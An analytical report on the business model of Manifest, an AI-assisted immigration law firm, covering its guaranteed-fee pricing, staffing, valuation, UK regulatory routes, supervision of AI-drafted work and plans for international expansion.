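### Outcomes-based fees and the price of a guarantee

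Manifest OS advertises "outcomes-based fixed pricing", which blurs two kinds of fee. A client pays a fixed fee whether the case succeeds or fails, while an outcomes-based fee depends on the result. The strictest outcomes-based fee is the contingency fee, which the client pays only if the case succeeds.

Manifest's Silver plan is an ordinary fixed fee. The Gold fee depends partly on the outcome: the client pays $8,500 if USCIS approves the petition, or $3,400 if USCIS doesn't approve it and the client takes the refund. Manifest Law lists the same legal services for both plans, so Gold clients seem to pay the extra $1,501 only for the guarantee.

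The Gold guarantee is expensive insurance for a typical O-1 client. At the national denial rate of about 9%, a $5,100 refund is worth $459 on average. The refund alone would justify the price only if the client's chance of denial were at least 29%. Gold clients can choose a free second filing instead, but even if that is worth a full Silver fee, its average value is only $630. Manifest probably makes a good profit on the guarantee, especially if its approval rate is as high as it claims. A client who couldn't afford to pay twice might still reasonably want it.

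The same promise would be much riskier for EB-1A petitions. At the 32.2% approval rate in Espinoza Jaen's latest figures, a 60% refund would cost the firm about $4,100 of every $10,000 in fees, compared with $540 for the O-1. Manifest would have to turn away many EB-1A applicants, charge more or restrict the guarantee.

American lawyers also have to follow rules on contingency fees, which depend on results. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.5, which most states have adopted in some form, the client must sign a written agreement that explains how the lawyer will calculate the fee. The rule bans contingency fees in criminal defence and most divorce work but not in visa cases. Every fee must also be reasonable. A firm can guarantee a refund, but it may not promise that a visa will be approved, because it does not control the decision.

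Lawyers generally have to keep money paid in advance in a separate client account until they have earned it. A refund promise makes it harder to tell when the fee has been earned, since the firm may finish its work months before USCIS decides. If Manifest spent the fees too early, a run of denials could leave it short of cash for refunds.

### The worry about cutting corners

Every hour a fixed-fee firm saves on a case adds to its profit. At the example's rates, a four-hour check of a thousand-page petition would cost about $480. That is 13% of the profit at the $8,500 fee but 37% at $6,000, so price competition makes skipping the check more tempting. The usual petition would cost less to check. Davidson says O-1 petitions run up to 100 to 200 pages, and at the same pace a lawyer could check 200 pages in about 50 minutes, for about $100.

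Manifest says its fees reward results, but the guarantee gives it only a limited reason to be careful. A denial costs it $5,100 on the Gold plan, so a $100 check pays for itself if it lowers the chance of denial by two percentage points. The $480 check would have to lower it by more than nine points, roughly the entire national denial rate. The Silver plan has no refund. If the firm charges a Silver client $3,000 for a reply that costs it $1,200, it makes an extra $1,800 when the first petition falls short.

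David Schellhase, a Manifest investor and former general counsel of Slack, argues that hourly billing has its own faults, since companies want speed and a predictable price while lawyers have to justify their hours. That is a fair point, and an hourly lawyer can also add hours to a case without improving it. But most immigration clients already pay fixed fees, so Manifest is better compared with a conventional fixed-fee firm. A rushed petition from a conventional firm may show signs of haste, whereas one drafted with AI can look polished even if nobody has checked it properly.

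Clients are probably best protected when they can leave, as an employer with 50 cases a year can. Including replies in the basic fee would protect an engineer who buys one petition better than a refund would, because the firm would then bear the cost of a weak first attempt.

### Why King wants small teams

Fixed fees also make spare staff expensive, which supports King's plan to keep teams small. At the example's rates, two lawyers and two support staff in a new office would cost $512,000 a year and could handle 320 automated cases, or $1,600 of staff time per case. If only 100 cases arrived, the staff cost would rise to $5,120 per case, and the other costs would bring the total to $8,220, almost the whole fee.

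A new office in an unfamiliar country will usually start with too few cases, so it makes sense to hire slowly. Staff alone for forty such offices would cost about $20 million a year, a third of the money Manifest OS raised in April, though salaries would vary widely between countries.

King told Rose that advising clients across many countries takes "a huge amount of data and knowledge". If the software stores that information, each office needs fewer people to look things up, and lawyers can spend more time with clients. King also thinks this would attract good practitioners, which matters more when each office has only a few.

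Absences are harder to cover in small teams, however. If one of two lawyers is ill in the week a government changes its salary rules, the other must handle every worried employer. A two-lawyer office will also struggle to provide an independent second review unless someone elsewhere knows that country's law. King may need regional reviewers, and paying them would reduce the savings.

Manifest has made much larger claims about productivity. In one job advert, Manifest Law promised to make lawyers "10x more productive and earn 3x more". If both were true, a lawyer's pay per case would fall by 70%, leaving a lot to divide between clients, the company and its investors. The firm's own totals don't show a tenfold gain. About 3,000 engagements in 18 months works out at 20 a year for each of its 100 lawyers. That average understates how many cases a busy lawyer handles, because many lawyers joined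 during the period and co-counsel have other clients, but it is far below the 160 in the example.

### The $60 million and the growth it assumes

Menlo Ventures led the April 2026 investment in Manifest OS, alongside Kleiner Perkins, First Round Capital and Quiet Capital. It was a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital, and it valued the company at $750 million. If that figure includes the new money, the investors received about 8% of the company for their $60 million.

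Investors are betting on a company that takes part in the whole legal service instead of only selling software. For each case in the example, a software supplier would collect $600, while the whole operation would make $3,800 after costs. How much of that $3,800 can go to Manifest OS depends on the ownership rules and on its unpublished contracts with the law firms.

Manifest OS called the round the largest Series A in the history of legal technology. Legal IT Insider pointed out that Eudia, another legal AI company, had raised $105 million the year before. A Manifest representative replied that only $30 million of that was committed upfront, and that Eudia would get the other $75 million if it acquired other companies. Manifest's claim therefore holds only if Eudia's conditional funding is excluded.

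The valuation is modest compared with the $5.6 billion that investors had put on Legora, another legal AI company, a month earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Manifest Raises $60 Million in Record Legal AI Funding Round*. But it is high for Manifest's likely revenue. The 3,000 engagements come to 2,000 a year, which at $8,500 each would bring in $17 million. Investors would then have valued the firm at about 44 times its annual revenue. Actual revenue could be lower if many engagements were small, or higher if the firm was growing quickly by April.

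Mishin claimed that revenue grew tenfold in 2026 but gave no figures. Ten times $17 million would be $170 million, or 20,000 cases at the same price. That seems implausible for a firm of this size, so probably either revenue grew from a much smaller base or only the corporate business grew that fast.

To triple the April investors' money in five years, Manifest OS would have to be worth $2.25 billion, ignoring any shares it issues later. At five times revenue, a price more typical of a software company than of a law firm, it would need $450 million in annual revenue. Starting from $17 million, it would have to grow by about 93% a year. At twice revenue, which buyers might pay for a services business, it would need more than $1.1 billion in annual revenue.

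O-1 petitions alone cannot bring in that much revenue. USCIS completed 23,417 O petitions in nine months, a rate of about 31,000 a year. Even if Manifest handled every one for $8,500, its revenue would be about $265 million. The rest would have to come from employers' routine visas, other countries and new areas of law.

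## Permission to give immigration advice in the UK

Between May and November 2026, Manifest's UK plan changed from getting an ABS licence to probably being regulated by the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA). As King says, a firm can do ordinary visa work without an ABS licence, but the choice still affects which staff can advise clients and what happens when a case goes badly wrong.

### Why there are two routes

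English law reserves only a few kinds of legal work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised lawyers, and immigration advice is not one of them. Under the *Immigration and Asylum Act 1999*, non-lawyers may give it if they register with a public body, now the IAA.

A firm with non-lawyer owners needs an ABS licence to do reserved work. A firm that only prepares visa applications does no reserved work, so outsiders can own it without one. This is simpler than in the US, where Manifest had to use Arizona's ABS programme. The UK route is also well used. In 2020 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) report *Delivering immigration advice and services* counted 1,612 organisations and 3,135 advisers registered with the IAA's predecessor, compared with 5,364 lawyers regulated by the SRA who did some immigration work.

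Manifest's new staffing plan probably explains much of the switch. In May, Legal Futures compared Manifest's platform to Keystone Law, a British firm whose lawyers run their own practices under a shared brand. In immigration, such a platform would need an authorised firm at its centre, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Immigration work* bars solicitors from doing immigration work as freelancers. A small team of employees, however, can register with the IAA.

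Speed may have been another reason. Mishin wanted to open before the end of 2026, but an ABS regulator has six months to decide an application and can extend that to nine. If Manifest had applied in May, it could still have been waiting the following February.

Manifest may need an ABS later anyway, because IAA registration covers only immigration and Mishin plans to add a second area of law in 2027. If the firm offered services in that area in England and they involved reserved work, IAA registration would not be enough.

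### Who may advise

Under the 1999 Act, immigration advice means advice about a particular person's UK immigration matter. The Act also covers immigration services, which include writing to the Home Office on someone's behalf. Only a "qualified person" may provide either in the course of a business, and this rule applies to charities too. Someone can qualify by registering with the IAA, being authorised by a legal regulator such as the SRA, or working under the supervision of a person who qualifies.

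The Immigration Advice Authority's *How to become a regulated immigration adviser* says that under the supervision rule, the solicitor's professional body must regulate the work itself, so having a solicitor check it is not enough. Manifest therefore can't make an unregistered London office lawful by paying an outside solicitor to approve applications prepared by its staff and software.

*Regulation of immigration advice and services* (2017), a briefing from ILPA, an association of immigration lawyers, explains that giving advice without permission is a crime under section 91 of the Act. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. According to CLEAR's *UK Immigration Advice Authority issues annual report*, the IAA carried out more audits, investigations and prosecutions in 2024/25 and planned closer oversight of corporate immigration teams and of companies giving visa guidance without registration.

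An exemption lets employers with a sponsor licence give free advice to the workers they sponsor, and to those workers' immediate families, about their sponsored visas. The London software company could therefore help its Brazilian engineer with her Skilled Worker application itself, and would need a qualified adviser only if it paid someone else to do it.

### What the Act leaves out

The definitions in *Part V Immigration Advisers and Immigration Service Providers* (2020) cover only UK matters, such as permission to enter the UK, British nationality and removal. Advice in London about an American O-1 visa or a German work permit is therefore outside the Act. King could run a worldwide immigration team from London and register only the people who handle UK cases, although other countries may have their own rules about who can advise.

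Whether advisers need to register also depends on where they are. In *Immigration Assistance* (2025), the Immigration Advice Authority gives the example of a student in Belfast who consults a firm in Dublin. The firm can advise her online or in Dublin without registering, but its representative would commit an offence by crossing the border to advise her in person. The same rule would apply to a Manifest lawyer in New York.

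| Work | Adviser's location | Does the Act require a qualified person? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's Skilled Worker application | London | Yes |
| The same application, by video call | New York | No |
| The same application, at a meeting in London | Visiting from New York | Yes |
| The engineer's American O-1 petition | London | No |
| A general briefing for an employer on the UK rules | London | No |
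| Managing an employer's allocation of sponsorship certificates | London | No |
| Checking an employer's compliance | London | No |
| Assigning a certificate to support one worker's visa extension | London | Yes |
| Advising another adviser, with no contact with the client | London | No |

Much of what Manifest could sell to British employers therefore needs no registration. Its expiry alerts, compliance checks and forecasts of next year's permits are mostly services to the employer. Manifest could start with these while it waited for the IAA's decision, but its staff could not answer when an HR manager asked what a particular worker should do. That could be awkward, since most of their conversations with HR managers would be about particular workers.

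Manifest could also advise British clients from New York indefinitely, but then no British regulator would have checked its knowledge of UK law. Opening in London under the IAA is better for clients, even if it is the less demanding of the two British routes.

The eligibility quiz is harder to classify. The Act refers to advice from a person who knows that it concerns a particular individual, and Parliament presumably had human advisers in mind in 1999. If Manifest's software assessed the engineer as eligible for a Skilled Worker visa, it would be unclear who had given the advice. The IAA counts an opinion on someone's options as advice if it is based on information they have provided, and a quiz does something close to that. The safest course would be to treat the result as regulated advice and make a registered adviser responsible for it.

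These boundaries could also change. Since February 2026, ministers have been able to amend the list of matters the Act covers by making regulations, without a new act of Parliament.

### Registering with the IAA

To register, a business must show that it is fit and competent. To be fit, it must have a record of honesty, legal compliance and sound finances, and be likely to follow the IAA's rules. The owners and the people who run it each complete part of the application. King would presumably be one of them, but she would have to become an adviser only if she gave advice herself.

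The Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) has a registration guide that does not require the people who run an advice business to be lawyers, and separate guidance on owners' fitness. An American parent company such as Manifest OS could probably own such a business if it passes the fitness check. The IAA might take longer to check the finances and history of an owner based abroad.

Advisers don't need a law degree or any other qualification, but they must prove their knowledge. The Immigration Advice Authority divides the work into three levels: advice and assistance, casework, and advocacy and representation.

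If the engineer's Skilled Worker application is straightforward, a Level 1 adviser could probably handle it. If the Home Office refuses it, she will usually have to ask for an administrative review, in which officials check the decision for mistakes. The Immigration Advice Authority (IAA)'s *Guidance on Competence 2021* (2021) allows Level 1 advisers to apply for most of these reviews. The update log for the IAA's newer registration guide, *IAA adviser registration explained* (2026), shows that the IAA added them to the guide's description of Level 1 work on 5 October 2026.

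The Immigration Advice Authority requires a Level 2 adviser for applications outside the normal Immigration Rules. Level 2 advisers may also draft witness statements and lodge appeals, but arguing an appeal before a tribunal requires Level 3. A firm that wants large employers as clients would probably need at least one Level 2 adviser, because a company with hundreds of foreign staff is bound to have some complicated cases.

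Every new adviser takes the Level 1 test, which has a multiple-choice part and questions about an immigration scenario. Candidates must pass both parts in one session. Those applying for a higher level may have to take further scenario papers. If someone applies at Level 2 or 3 and fails the Level 1 test, the IAA refuses the application and keeps the fee. The IAA may also check the applicant's criminal record, visit the business and question advisers in person.

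The test may delay the London office, because a new adviser's start date could depend more on the exam timetable than on how quickly Manifest can hire. An update to *How to become a regulated immigration adviser* (2025) says candidates get their results in about three weeks and most registration decisions follow soon afterwards. But the Immigration Advice Authority's *IAA Newsletter* (2026) warned in July that some tests might be disrupted while the Authority looked for a new exam provider. In September the Authority announced important changes to the tests.

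It would be easier for Manifest to hire advisers who are already registered. If they move from another IAA firm within six months and stay at the same level, Manifest can add them to its registration without a full application, but only once it is registered itself.

The fees are small. According to the Office of the Immigration Services Commissioner's *Registration and continued registration fees* (2024), a firm pays £733 a year for Level 1. A firm with up to four advisers at Level 2 or 3 pays £2,232 to register and £1,646 for each annual renewal, or £5,524 over three years. These amounts may rise, because ministers gained wider powers in February 2026 to set fees, including charges for the tests.

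Registered firms must also have professional indemnity insurance, which pays clients' claims for negligence. PolicyBee, which sells this insurance, says the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) recommends at least £250,000 of cover. The IAA aims to audit new firms within 12 months, according to its *Regulations that immigration advisers must follow*.

### The two routes compared

The table compares an IAA-registered business with an SRA-licensed ABS. For a large employer, the main differences are in judicial review, insurance and legal privilege.

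| | IAA registration | SRA-licensed ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Who may own it? | Probably anyone the IAA finds fit | Non-lawyers, but the SRA must approve stakes of 10% or more |
| Where may its advisers work? | Anywhere in the UK | England and Wales |
| Visa applications | Yes, within each adviser's level | Yes |
| Tribunal appeals | Level 3 advisers | Yes |
| Judicial review | May only manage the case while a barrister conducts it | Yes |
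| Complaints | To the IAA | Legal Ombudsman for poor service to individuals and very small businesses, SRA for misconduct |
| Insurance | Required, with about £250,000 recommended | Required, usually at least £3 million for a company |
| Fund for stolen client money | No equivalent | SRA Compensation Fund, but not for larger companies |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes |
| Legal privilege | Doubtful if the adviser is not a lawyer | Yes, for legal advice |
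| Title "solicitor" | Solicitors may use it but must say that the IAA regulates them | Solicitors may use it |
| May employed solicitors advise the public? | Only as IAA advisers | Yes |

The ownership check for an ABS would probably have been a minor obstacle. The investors in Manifest OS's April round together received about 8% of the company, so none would have crossed the 10% threshold through that round alone. The SRA would still have examined the parent company and probably Mishin. It would also have required compliance officers, including one responsible for the firm's finances, which is a lot of administration for a handful of people.

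### Employing solicitors in London

King wants to employ lawyers as well as other immigration professionals, but IAA registration is less convenient for employing lawyers. The Immigration Advice Authority's *IAA regulation and solicitors* explains that a solicitor in a commercial IAA firm must apply to become an IAA adviser and take its tests. Experienced immigration solicitors from large law firms may not want to take these tests, which include multiple-choice questions on immigration.

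Solicitors who join can keep their practising certificates and their title. But they act as IAA advisers, can do only work the IAA has authorised them to do, and must make sure clients know who regulates them. If the SRA's code conflicts with the IAA's, the IAA's prevails. Complaints about their advice also go to the IAA.

In an ABS, neither the solicitors nor the staff they supervise need IAA registration, but the solicitors are responsible for those staff's work. If the London office had two solicitors and four caseworkers, all advising clients, it would need no IAA authorisation as an ABS. As an IAA firm, it would generally need authorisation for all six, although trainees may work under a supervision scheme that the IAA has approved. The IAA route is therefore easiest for a very small office and becomes more burdensome as the team grows.

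The name "Manifest Law" might also confuse clients, who could reasonably assume the company is a solicitors' firm. A solicitor's title in an email signature would strengthen that impression. The IAA itself has said that having several regulators "creates a confusing landscape", as Legal Futures' *There aren’t enough immigration advisers, says rebranded regulator* reported. Manifest could avoid most of the problem by naming its regulator and explaining the limits of its work in the first engagement letter.

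### What the regulators say about AI

The IAA seems to have said very little publicly about AI. The July newsletter lists a training video called "AI in the Tribunal", which the IAA shared only with advisers and their firms' main contacts. An ordinary work visa application never reaches a tribunal, so the video may not help much with the work Manifest plans to do.

The Immigration Advice Authority's general rules still apply when advisers use AI. Its *Code of Standards* (2024) sets out nine principles for firms and advisers, and an adviser who sends the Home Office a false statement is responsible for it even if software wrote it. But a firm planning to use AI throughout its work would probably want answers to more specific questions, such as whether it must tell clients about the software and how closely an adviser must check a draft.

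Australia's regulator, the Office of the Migration Agents Registration Authority, has gone further by publishing guidance on migration agents' use of AI and the professional duties that still apply, according to Migration Alliance's *OMARA Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Migration Assistance* (2026). The IAA could fairly easily publish similar guidance.

The SRA has more experience with AI. It authorised Garfield, an AI-based law firm, in 2025, and in August 2026 it was investigating possible misuse of AI by solicitors. Its immigration guidance doesn't mention AI, but its advice on supervision applies well to AI-assisted work. Supervisors should have clear oversight of live work "at all key stages" and should know something about every case or check a meaningful sample. For high-risk work such as asylum, they may need to know something about every file.

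The Solicitors Regulation Authority describes a solicitor who claimed that the person he supervised was too competent to need close supervision. Investigators found no evidence that he had reviewed or signed off any files. A firm that skipped checks because its software was usually right would be making much the same argument. To avoid this, Manifest would need to check its software's work and record every check, including those that led to no changes.

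The Home Office also expects to deal with identifiable people. Its guidance, *Working with immigration advisers* (2026), tells caseworkers what to do when an adviser writes without giving a name. Manifest would be wise to put a named adviser on its correspondence, however much of an application the software prepares.

The SRA's expectations for an AI-native firm are better developed than the IAA's, which leave more to the firm's judgement. The IAA's approach gives Manifest more freedom at first, but less certainty about what an auditor would accept.

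### Would business clients be less protected?

For a routine Skilled Worker application, the SRA route is probably not much better than the IAA route. The IAA may be stricter about knowledge, because it tests new advisers on immigration law, while the SRA lets solicitors take on immigration work without a separate immigration exam. Large employers also gain less from the SRA's protections than the table suggests, because they are too big to use the Legal Ombudsman or the Compensation Fund. On either route, they would have to rely on their contract, a negligence claim and the firm's insurance.

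The amount of insurance Manifest carries could matter a lot. Suppose Manifest fails to report changes for a company with 40 sponsored workers, and the Home Office revokes the company's sponsor licence. If replacing each worker costs £15,000, the company loses £600,000. With a £250,000 policy, Manifest would have to pay the other £350,000 itself, while a £3 million policy would cover the whole loss. A large employer can insist on more cover before it signs, but a small start-up may not think to ask.

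The employer would also want to fight the revocation, but it has no right of appeal. It would usually need judicial review, in which a court decides whether the Home Office acted lawfully. *Judicial Review Case Management*, published by the Immigration Advice Authority (IAA), explains that IAA advisers in England and Wales cannot represent clients in these cases. An adviser with Level 3 status and extra authorisation can manage the case, but the IAA requires a barrister licensed to conduct litigation to take the formal steps. Manifest would have to bring in a barrister or another firm at a time when the client needed to act quickly.

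Legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice out of court proceedings, could matter even earlier. Suppose the employer discovers that it has underpaid ten sponsored workers and emails its adviser to ask how serious this is. If the adviser is a solicitor in a law firm, the emails are normally privileged. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to accountants who give legal advice on tax, and the same reasoning would probably exclude a registered adviser who is not a lawyer. A court could then order the employer to hand over the emails, even if they were confidential.

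A solicitor employed by the IAA firm might still be able to give privileged advice, but the client would have to argue about what capacity the solicitor was acting in. An employer with a sensitive compliance problem would do better to consult a conventional law firm from the start.

Some of Manifest's work could also fall outside the IAA's complaints system. The Act does not cover general compliance work for employers or advice on other countries' visas, both of which are central to what King plans to sell. Misconduct in that work might still count against the firm's fitness to be registered. In an SRA firm, the same codes would apply to that work and to UK visa applications, so a client would not have to work out which parts of a global contract were regulated.

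The Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) should eventually be able to do more for clients who lose money. Its *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act* (2025) describes new powers to order refunds and compensation of up to £250,000, impose fines of up to £15,000 and immediately suspend advisers who pose a serious risk. These powers were probably not yet in force by August 2026. EIN, an immigration law news service, reported that the regulations made in June brought in new right-to-work rules for employers (2026) and that the next set concerned deadlines for appeals (2026). Once the compensation power starts, a complaint by a client of an IAA-registered adviser could in principle bring more than the Legal Ombudsman's usual limit of £50,000.

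The lighter route seems reasonable for a small office that mainly files visa applications. It is less suited to the service King describes, in which one firm manages a company's entire immigration programme, because the employer would still need a separate law firm for its most serious problems.

### How a client can check

Clients should check which regulator, if any, covers Manifest before paying for UK advice. The Immigration Advice Authority's *Public urged to check immigration advisers are regulated* (2026) directs people to its online Adviser Register, which shows each firm's authorised advisers and their levels. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has a public register of solicitors and firms.

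Clients should search for the company named in their engagement letter, because several entities already use the Manifest brand in the US. If that company is British, the UK's company register, Companies House, should also list its directors and, in most cases, anyone who controls more than 25% of it. The register could therefore show more about who owns a London company than Manifest has published about its Arizona firm.

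## What it takes to work in more than 100 countries

To have 40 offices within a year, Manifest would need to open one about every nine days. In mid-2026 it advertised coverage of 20 or more jurisdictions, so it would also need to add about 80 to reach 100, or about three every two weeks.

King wants a team in every country on the list, but 40 offices can house teams in at most 40 of them. For the other 60 or more, the team would have to work from another country or belong to another firm. King has heard doubts about this kind of plan before, and told Rose that Mishin's pace was "what I used to think was possible before everybody told me it wasn't".

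### The networks that already exist

In September 2025, Fragomen, the best-known specialist in corporate immigration, had 6,000 staff and more than 60 offices, and offered support in over 170 countries. It therefore had no office in most of the countries it covered. Manifest plans a similar ratio of offices to countries, so its plan is not unusual in that respect.

Fragomen has far more people per office, roughly 100. If Manifest put four people in each of its 40 offices, it would need 160, more than the 100 or so lawyers it had in April, including co-counsel. Legal Futures reported that more than 100 lawyers had joined out of 5,000 who applied, or about 2%. At that rate, Manifest would need about 4,000 applicants to find two lawyers for each office.

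Fragomen, founded in 1951, built its network over decades. Erickson Immigration Group, a smaller American firm, began its immigration practice in 1998. More than 25 years later, its London office brought its total to six, a number Manifest would have to open in under eight weeks. Erickson's other offices are in Washington, San Francisco, Dublin, Melbourne and Singapore, and partner firms cover other countries through what it calls its Global Alliance.

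To operate in 26 countries, Newland Chase relied on acquired companies, including King's own, and outside firms that King managed, according to Envoy Global. She therefore knows the main alternatives to opening an office.

These histories suggest that a firm can serve many countries long before it has offices in them. They don't prove that Manifest's timetable is impossible, because none of these firms seems to have tried to build a network in a year, and for much of their history the firms had no cheap video calls or shared online case files.

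### Own staff, a partner firm or a purchase

Manifest can hire its own people in a country, pay a local firm to handle cases, or buy a firm that already works there.

| | Own staff | Partner firm | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $500,000 a year for two lawyers and two support staff at US rates | Little at first, then a fee for each case | The purchase price, plus the cost of moving staff and files to new software |
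| Speed | Usually months, longer if advisers need a licence | Often weeks | Usually months |
| Control | High | Limited to what the contract requires | High on paper, but key people may leave |
| Main risk | Too few cases to pay for the team | Uneven quality, and a partner that puts its own clients first | Paying for clients who then go elsewhere |

The best choice depends mostly on the number of cases. Suppose a partner firm charges Manifest $2,500 for each work permit. A four-person team costing $512,000 a year would have to handle about 205 permits a year to be cheaper, and a team half that size would need about 102. Manifest might reach that volume in Canada or Germany within a few years, but seems unlikely to in Paraguay, where even a large employer may need only one permit a year.

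Hiring immigration lawyers is easier for a firm that already does other legal work in the country. K&L Gates' *Immigration Practices* lists immigration teams in the US, the UK, Australia, Japan, Singapore and China. K&L Gates is a general law firm, so its immigration lawyers can share offices and clients with colleagues in other fields. Manifest would have to pay for each new office from immigration work alone.

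Buying firms is faster than starting them, but still much slower than Manifest's timetable. Lawfront, a British group backed by private equity, had bought 18 law firms by September 2026, according to LawFuel's *Lawfront Hits £175m As Private Equity Legal Roll-Up Adds Two More Firms* (2026). Those purchases took about five years and were all in one country.

The target of 100 jurisdictions looks achievable if Manifest counts every country where a partner firm will take its cases. Signing 80 partners in a year would be a lot of work, but the work is mainly checking firms and agreeing contracts. Manifest looks very unlikely to reach its target of 40 offices with its own teams, unless it counts a rented room with two people as an office.

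### The purchase of DiRaimondo & Schroeder

Manifest has already tried buying a firm. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *AI法律初创收购律所 开启硅谷律所整合新浪潮* (2026) that Manifest was acquiring DiRaimondo & Schroeder, a business immigration firm in New York. According to the short item, the price was about $5 million, mostly in shares, and the founders had turned down an eight-figure offer from a private equity firm. The staff will join Manifest Law and use Manifest OS for their administrative work.

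These details need some caution because the item credits no source for them and gives the firm's age as 14. Sarah Schroeder, a founder, however, told the network Women Owned Law that the firm opened in January 2015, which would make it almost 12 (*October 2023 Member Spotlight* (2023)).

An eight-figure offer is at least $10 million, so the founders apparently took half as much or less. That could still be reasonable if they expect the shares to rise. Suppose they received $1 million in cash and $4 million in Manifest OS shares at April's $750 million valuation. They would end up with $10 million if the shares rose to $9 million, which would value the company at about $1.7 billion, assuming it issued no new shares. They may also have preferred Manifest's software or its plans for their staff.

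It is not clear which Manifest company is the buyer. New York does not let non-lawyers own a law firm, so Manifest OS could not take over the firm outright. The lawyers may be moving to the lawyer-owned part of the group while Manifest OS pays for the rest of the business, such as its systems and administrative staff.

For the money, Manifest gets a firm whose clients are mostly companies, and a useful record of how the government decides cases. Co-founder Dana DiRaimondo said in *Inside Immigration Strategy*, an interview on the website of the marketing agency Market My Market, that the firm tracks every request for evidence it receives, to spot new trends and difficult officers. If one of those officers questions a petition, the firm may withdraw it and file again in the hope of getting a different officer. Manifest could use the firm's record across many more cases.

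The clients are a less secure asset. Both founders had left the same large immigration firm to start their own, and Schroeder recalled that several clients followed them, so they were busy almost immediately. Another client followed six years after she had left the old firm. If the founders leave Manifest, some of these clients may follow them again. Paying mostly in shares is a sensible precaution, particularly if the founders have to stay for several years to keep all their shares.

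The purchase does not add a new country, because Manifest already had an office in New York. Expanding to the rest of the world through similar purchases would also be expensive. Forty purchases at $5 million each would cost $200 million, more than a quarter of Manifest OS's April valuation. Paying a fifth of that cost in cash would use $40 million of the $60 million raised.

Manifest will also compete with private equity and other AI companies for good firms. Illinois has tightened its rules for companies that manage law firms, but dealmakers still expect private equity to invest in well-structured deals, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *PE's Law Firm Roll-Up Strategy Faces New Guardrails, But Not Roadblocks* (2026). Crosby, a two-year-old AI start-up that reviews contracts, has bid for some assets of Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a famous New York firm that is winding down, according to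 The Information's *Legal AI Startup Bids for Assets of Fallen Law Firm Weil Gotshal*.

### One employer, three countries

Suppose a London software company is sending a designer to Berlin, a manager to Toronto and a salesperson to Singapore. On its page for global employers, Manifest Law promises such a client an account manager in the US, local counsel, and support staff in each time zone. The client would get one bill and one set of reports.

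The designer would probably apply for an EU Blue Card, a permit for skilled workers with a degree or, in some fields, equivalent experience. In Germany, she would have to earn at least €50,700 a year in 2026, or about €45,900 in a shortage occupation. The manager could use Canada's route for transfers within a company if he can show that he has worked for the business for at least a year and that his new job is senior or specialised enough. The salesperson needs an Employment Pass from Singapore, which sets a minimum salary that rises with age. Most applicants must also score 40 points on a test based on their pay, their qualifications and the employer's existing workforce.

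| Move | Software | Central team | Local counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer to Berlin | Compares her salary with the threshold | Gets the German contract from HR | Decides whether her degree and job qualify |
| Manager to Toronto | Drafts an account of his duties from his CV and the organisation chart | Checks that the account matches his real job | Decides whether the job is senior enough and takes responsibility for the application |
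| Salesperson to Singapore | Estimates the points from pay and staff data | Finds missing data about the employer's workforce | Confirms the score and files the application |

Manifest's American experience would help most in the Toronto case, because the application requires arguing that a job meets a loosely worded standard. In the other two cases, the software serves mainly as a calculator and checklist.

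The central team is most useful for spotting problems that no local firm can see. If the manager's permit will be a month late and the other two can't start work without him, the account manager can warn the company before it ends three leases in London. But the Toronto firm has to record the delay first. A partner firm probably has its own case system, and its staff may not want to enter every update in a second one. If nobody in Toronto updates the dashboard, it will still show "on track" and mislead the company, so an accurate email would be better.

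Manifest also has to pay for coordination, which it includes in its fixed price for each case. If the Toronto firm charges $2,500 and Manifest charges the employer $3,000, the $500 difference pays for about four hours of a central lawyer's time at $120 an hour and leaves nothing for software or profit.

### Who may give the advice

Even a London adviser who knows the rules well can't always handle these cases alone. Germany's Legal Services Act reserves most advice on individual legal problems for lawyers. Relocation companies may give some legal help as a minor part of another service, such as finding the designer a flat and registering her address. The act also covers advice given from abroad if it concerns German law, so advising by video call would not avoid it.

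Canada allows only its lawyers, Quebec's notaries, some paralegals, and consultants licensed by the College of Immigration and Citizenship Consultants to charge for immigration advice. Consultants need a specialist diploma, must pass an exam, and generally have to be Canadian citizens or permanent residents. The restriction also applies to paid representatives outside Canada, so Manifest could not train a few people in London to handle the manager's application.

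Australia has a similar system, in which advisers who are not practising lawyers must register as migration agents. Registration normally requires a graduate diploma and an exam, and is open only to citizens, permanent residents and some New Zealanders. But advisers who work outside Australia don't have to register, so Manifest could handle Australian applications from London without an Australian licence, much as it could handle British ones from New York. New Zealand closed this gap by requiring advisers anywhere in the world to have a licence or an exemption, such as the one for its own lawyers.

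Singapore treats immigration work partly as recruitment. A company that applies for work passes on behalf of employers generally needs an employment agency licence, and its staff have to pass a course. An immigration lawyer from London might not think to check for that rule.

These requirements make partner firms more attractive, since they already have the right people and licences. The requirements also limit how far AI can shrink a team. In each country where only a licensed person may advise, Manifest needs one, even if the software leaves that person only a few hours of work.

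### Who may own the firm

Outside ownership is a bigger obstacle to buying a law firm than to partnering with one. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may ban purely financial investors from law firms to protect lawyers' independence. The case concerned a German law firm whose licence the Munich bar had withdrawn after an Austrian company that was not a law firm bought 51% of its shares.

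Manifest OS therefore could not buy an ordinary German law firm and run it as a subsidiary. It could sell software and administrative services to a firm owned by German lawyers, as it may already do in parts of the US, as long as the contract didn't give it control of the lawyers' work. Or it could refer cases to a German partner. In Australia, by contrast, outsiders may own law firms, and one firm listed on the stock exchange in 2007. King will need a different structure in each country, even if clients see the same name and portal.

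### Moving the clients' files

An immigration file usually contains a passport, salary details and family records. It may also include medical results or a criminal record certificate. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Manifest would need a legal basis for sending the designer's file from Berlin to a server in the US.

To receive data from Europe, an American company can get certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework or sign standard contract terms approved by the European Commission. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier transatlantic schemes, in 2015 and 2020. A lower EU court upheld the current one in September 2025, but a firm that relied on it alone might have to change its contracts quickly if this scheme were struck down too.

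Manifest Law advertises GDPR compliance on its page for global employers but does not say there how it makes these transfers. A careful employer would ask where Manifest stores the files, whether staff in other countries can open them, and whether an AI supplier receives copies. Even if Manifest keeps European files on a European server, opening them from New York can count as a transfer.

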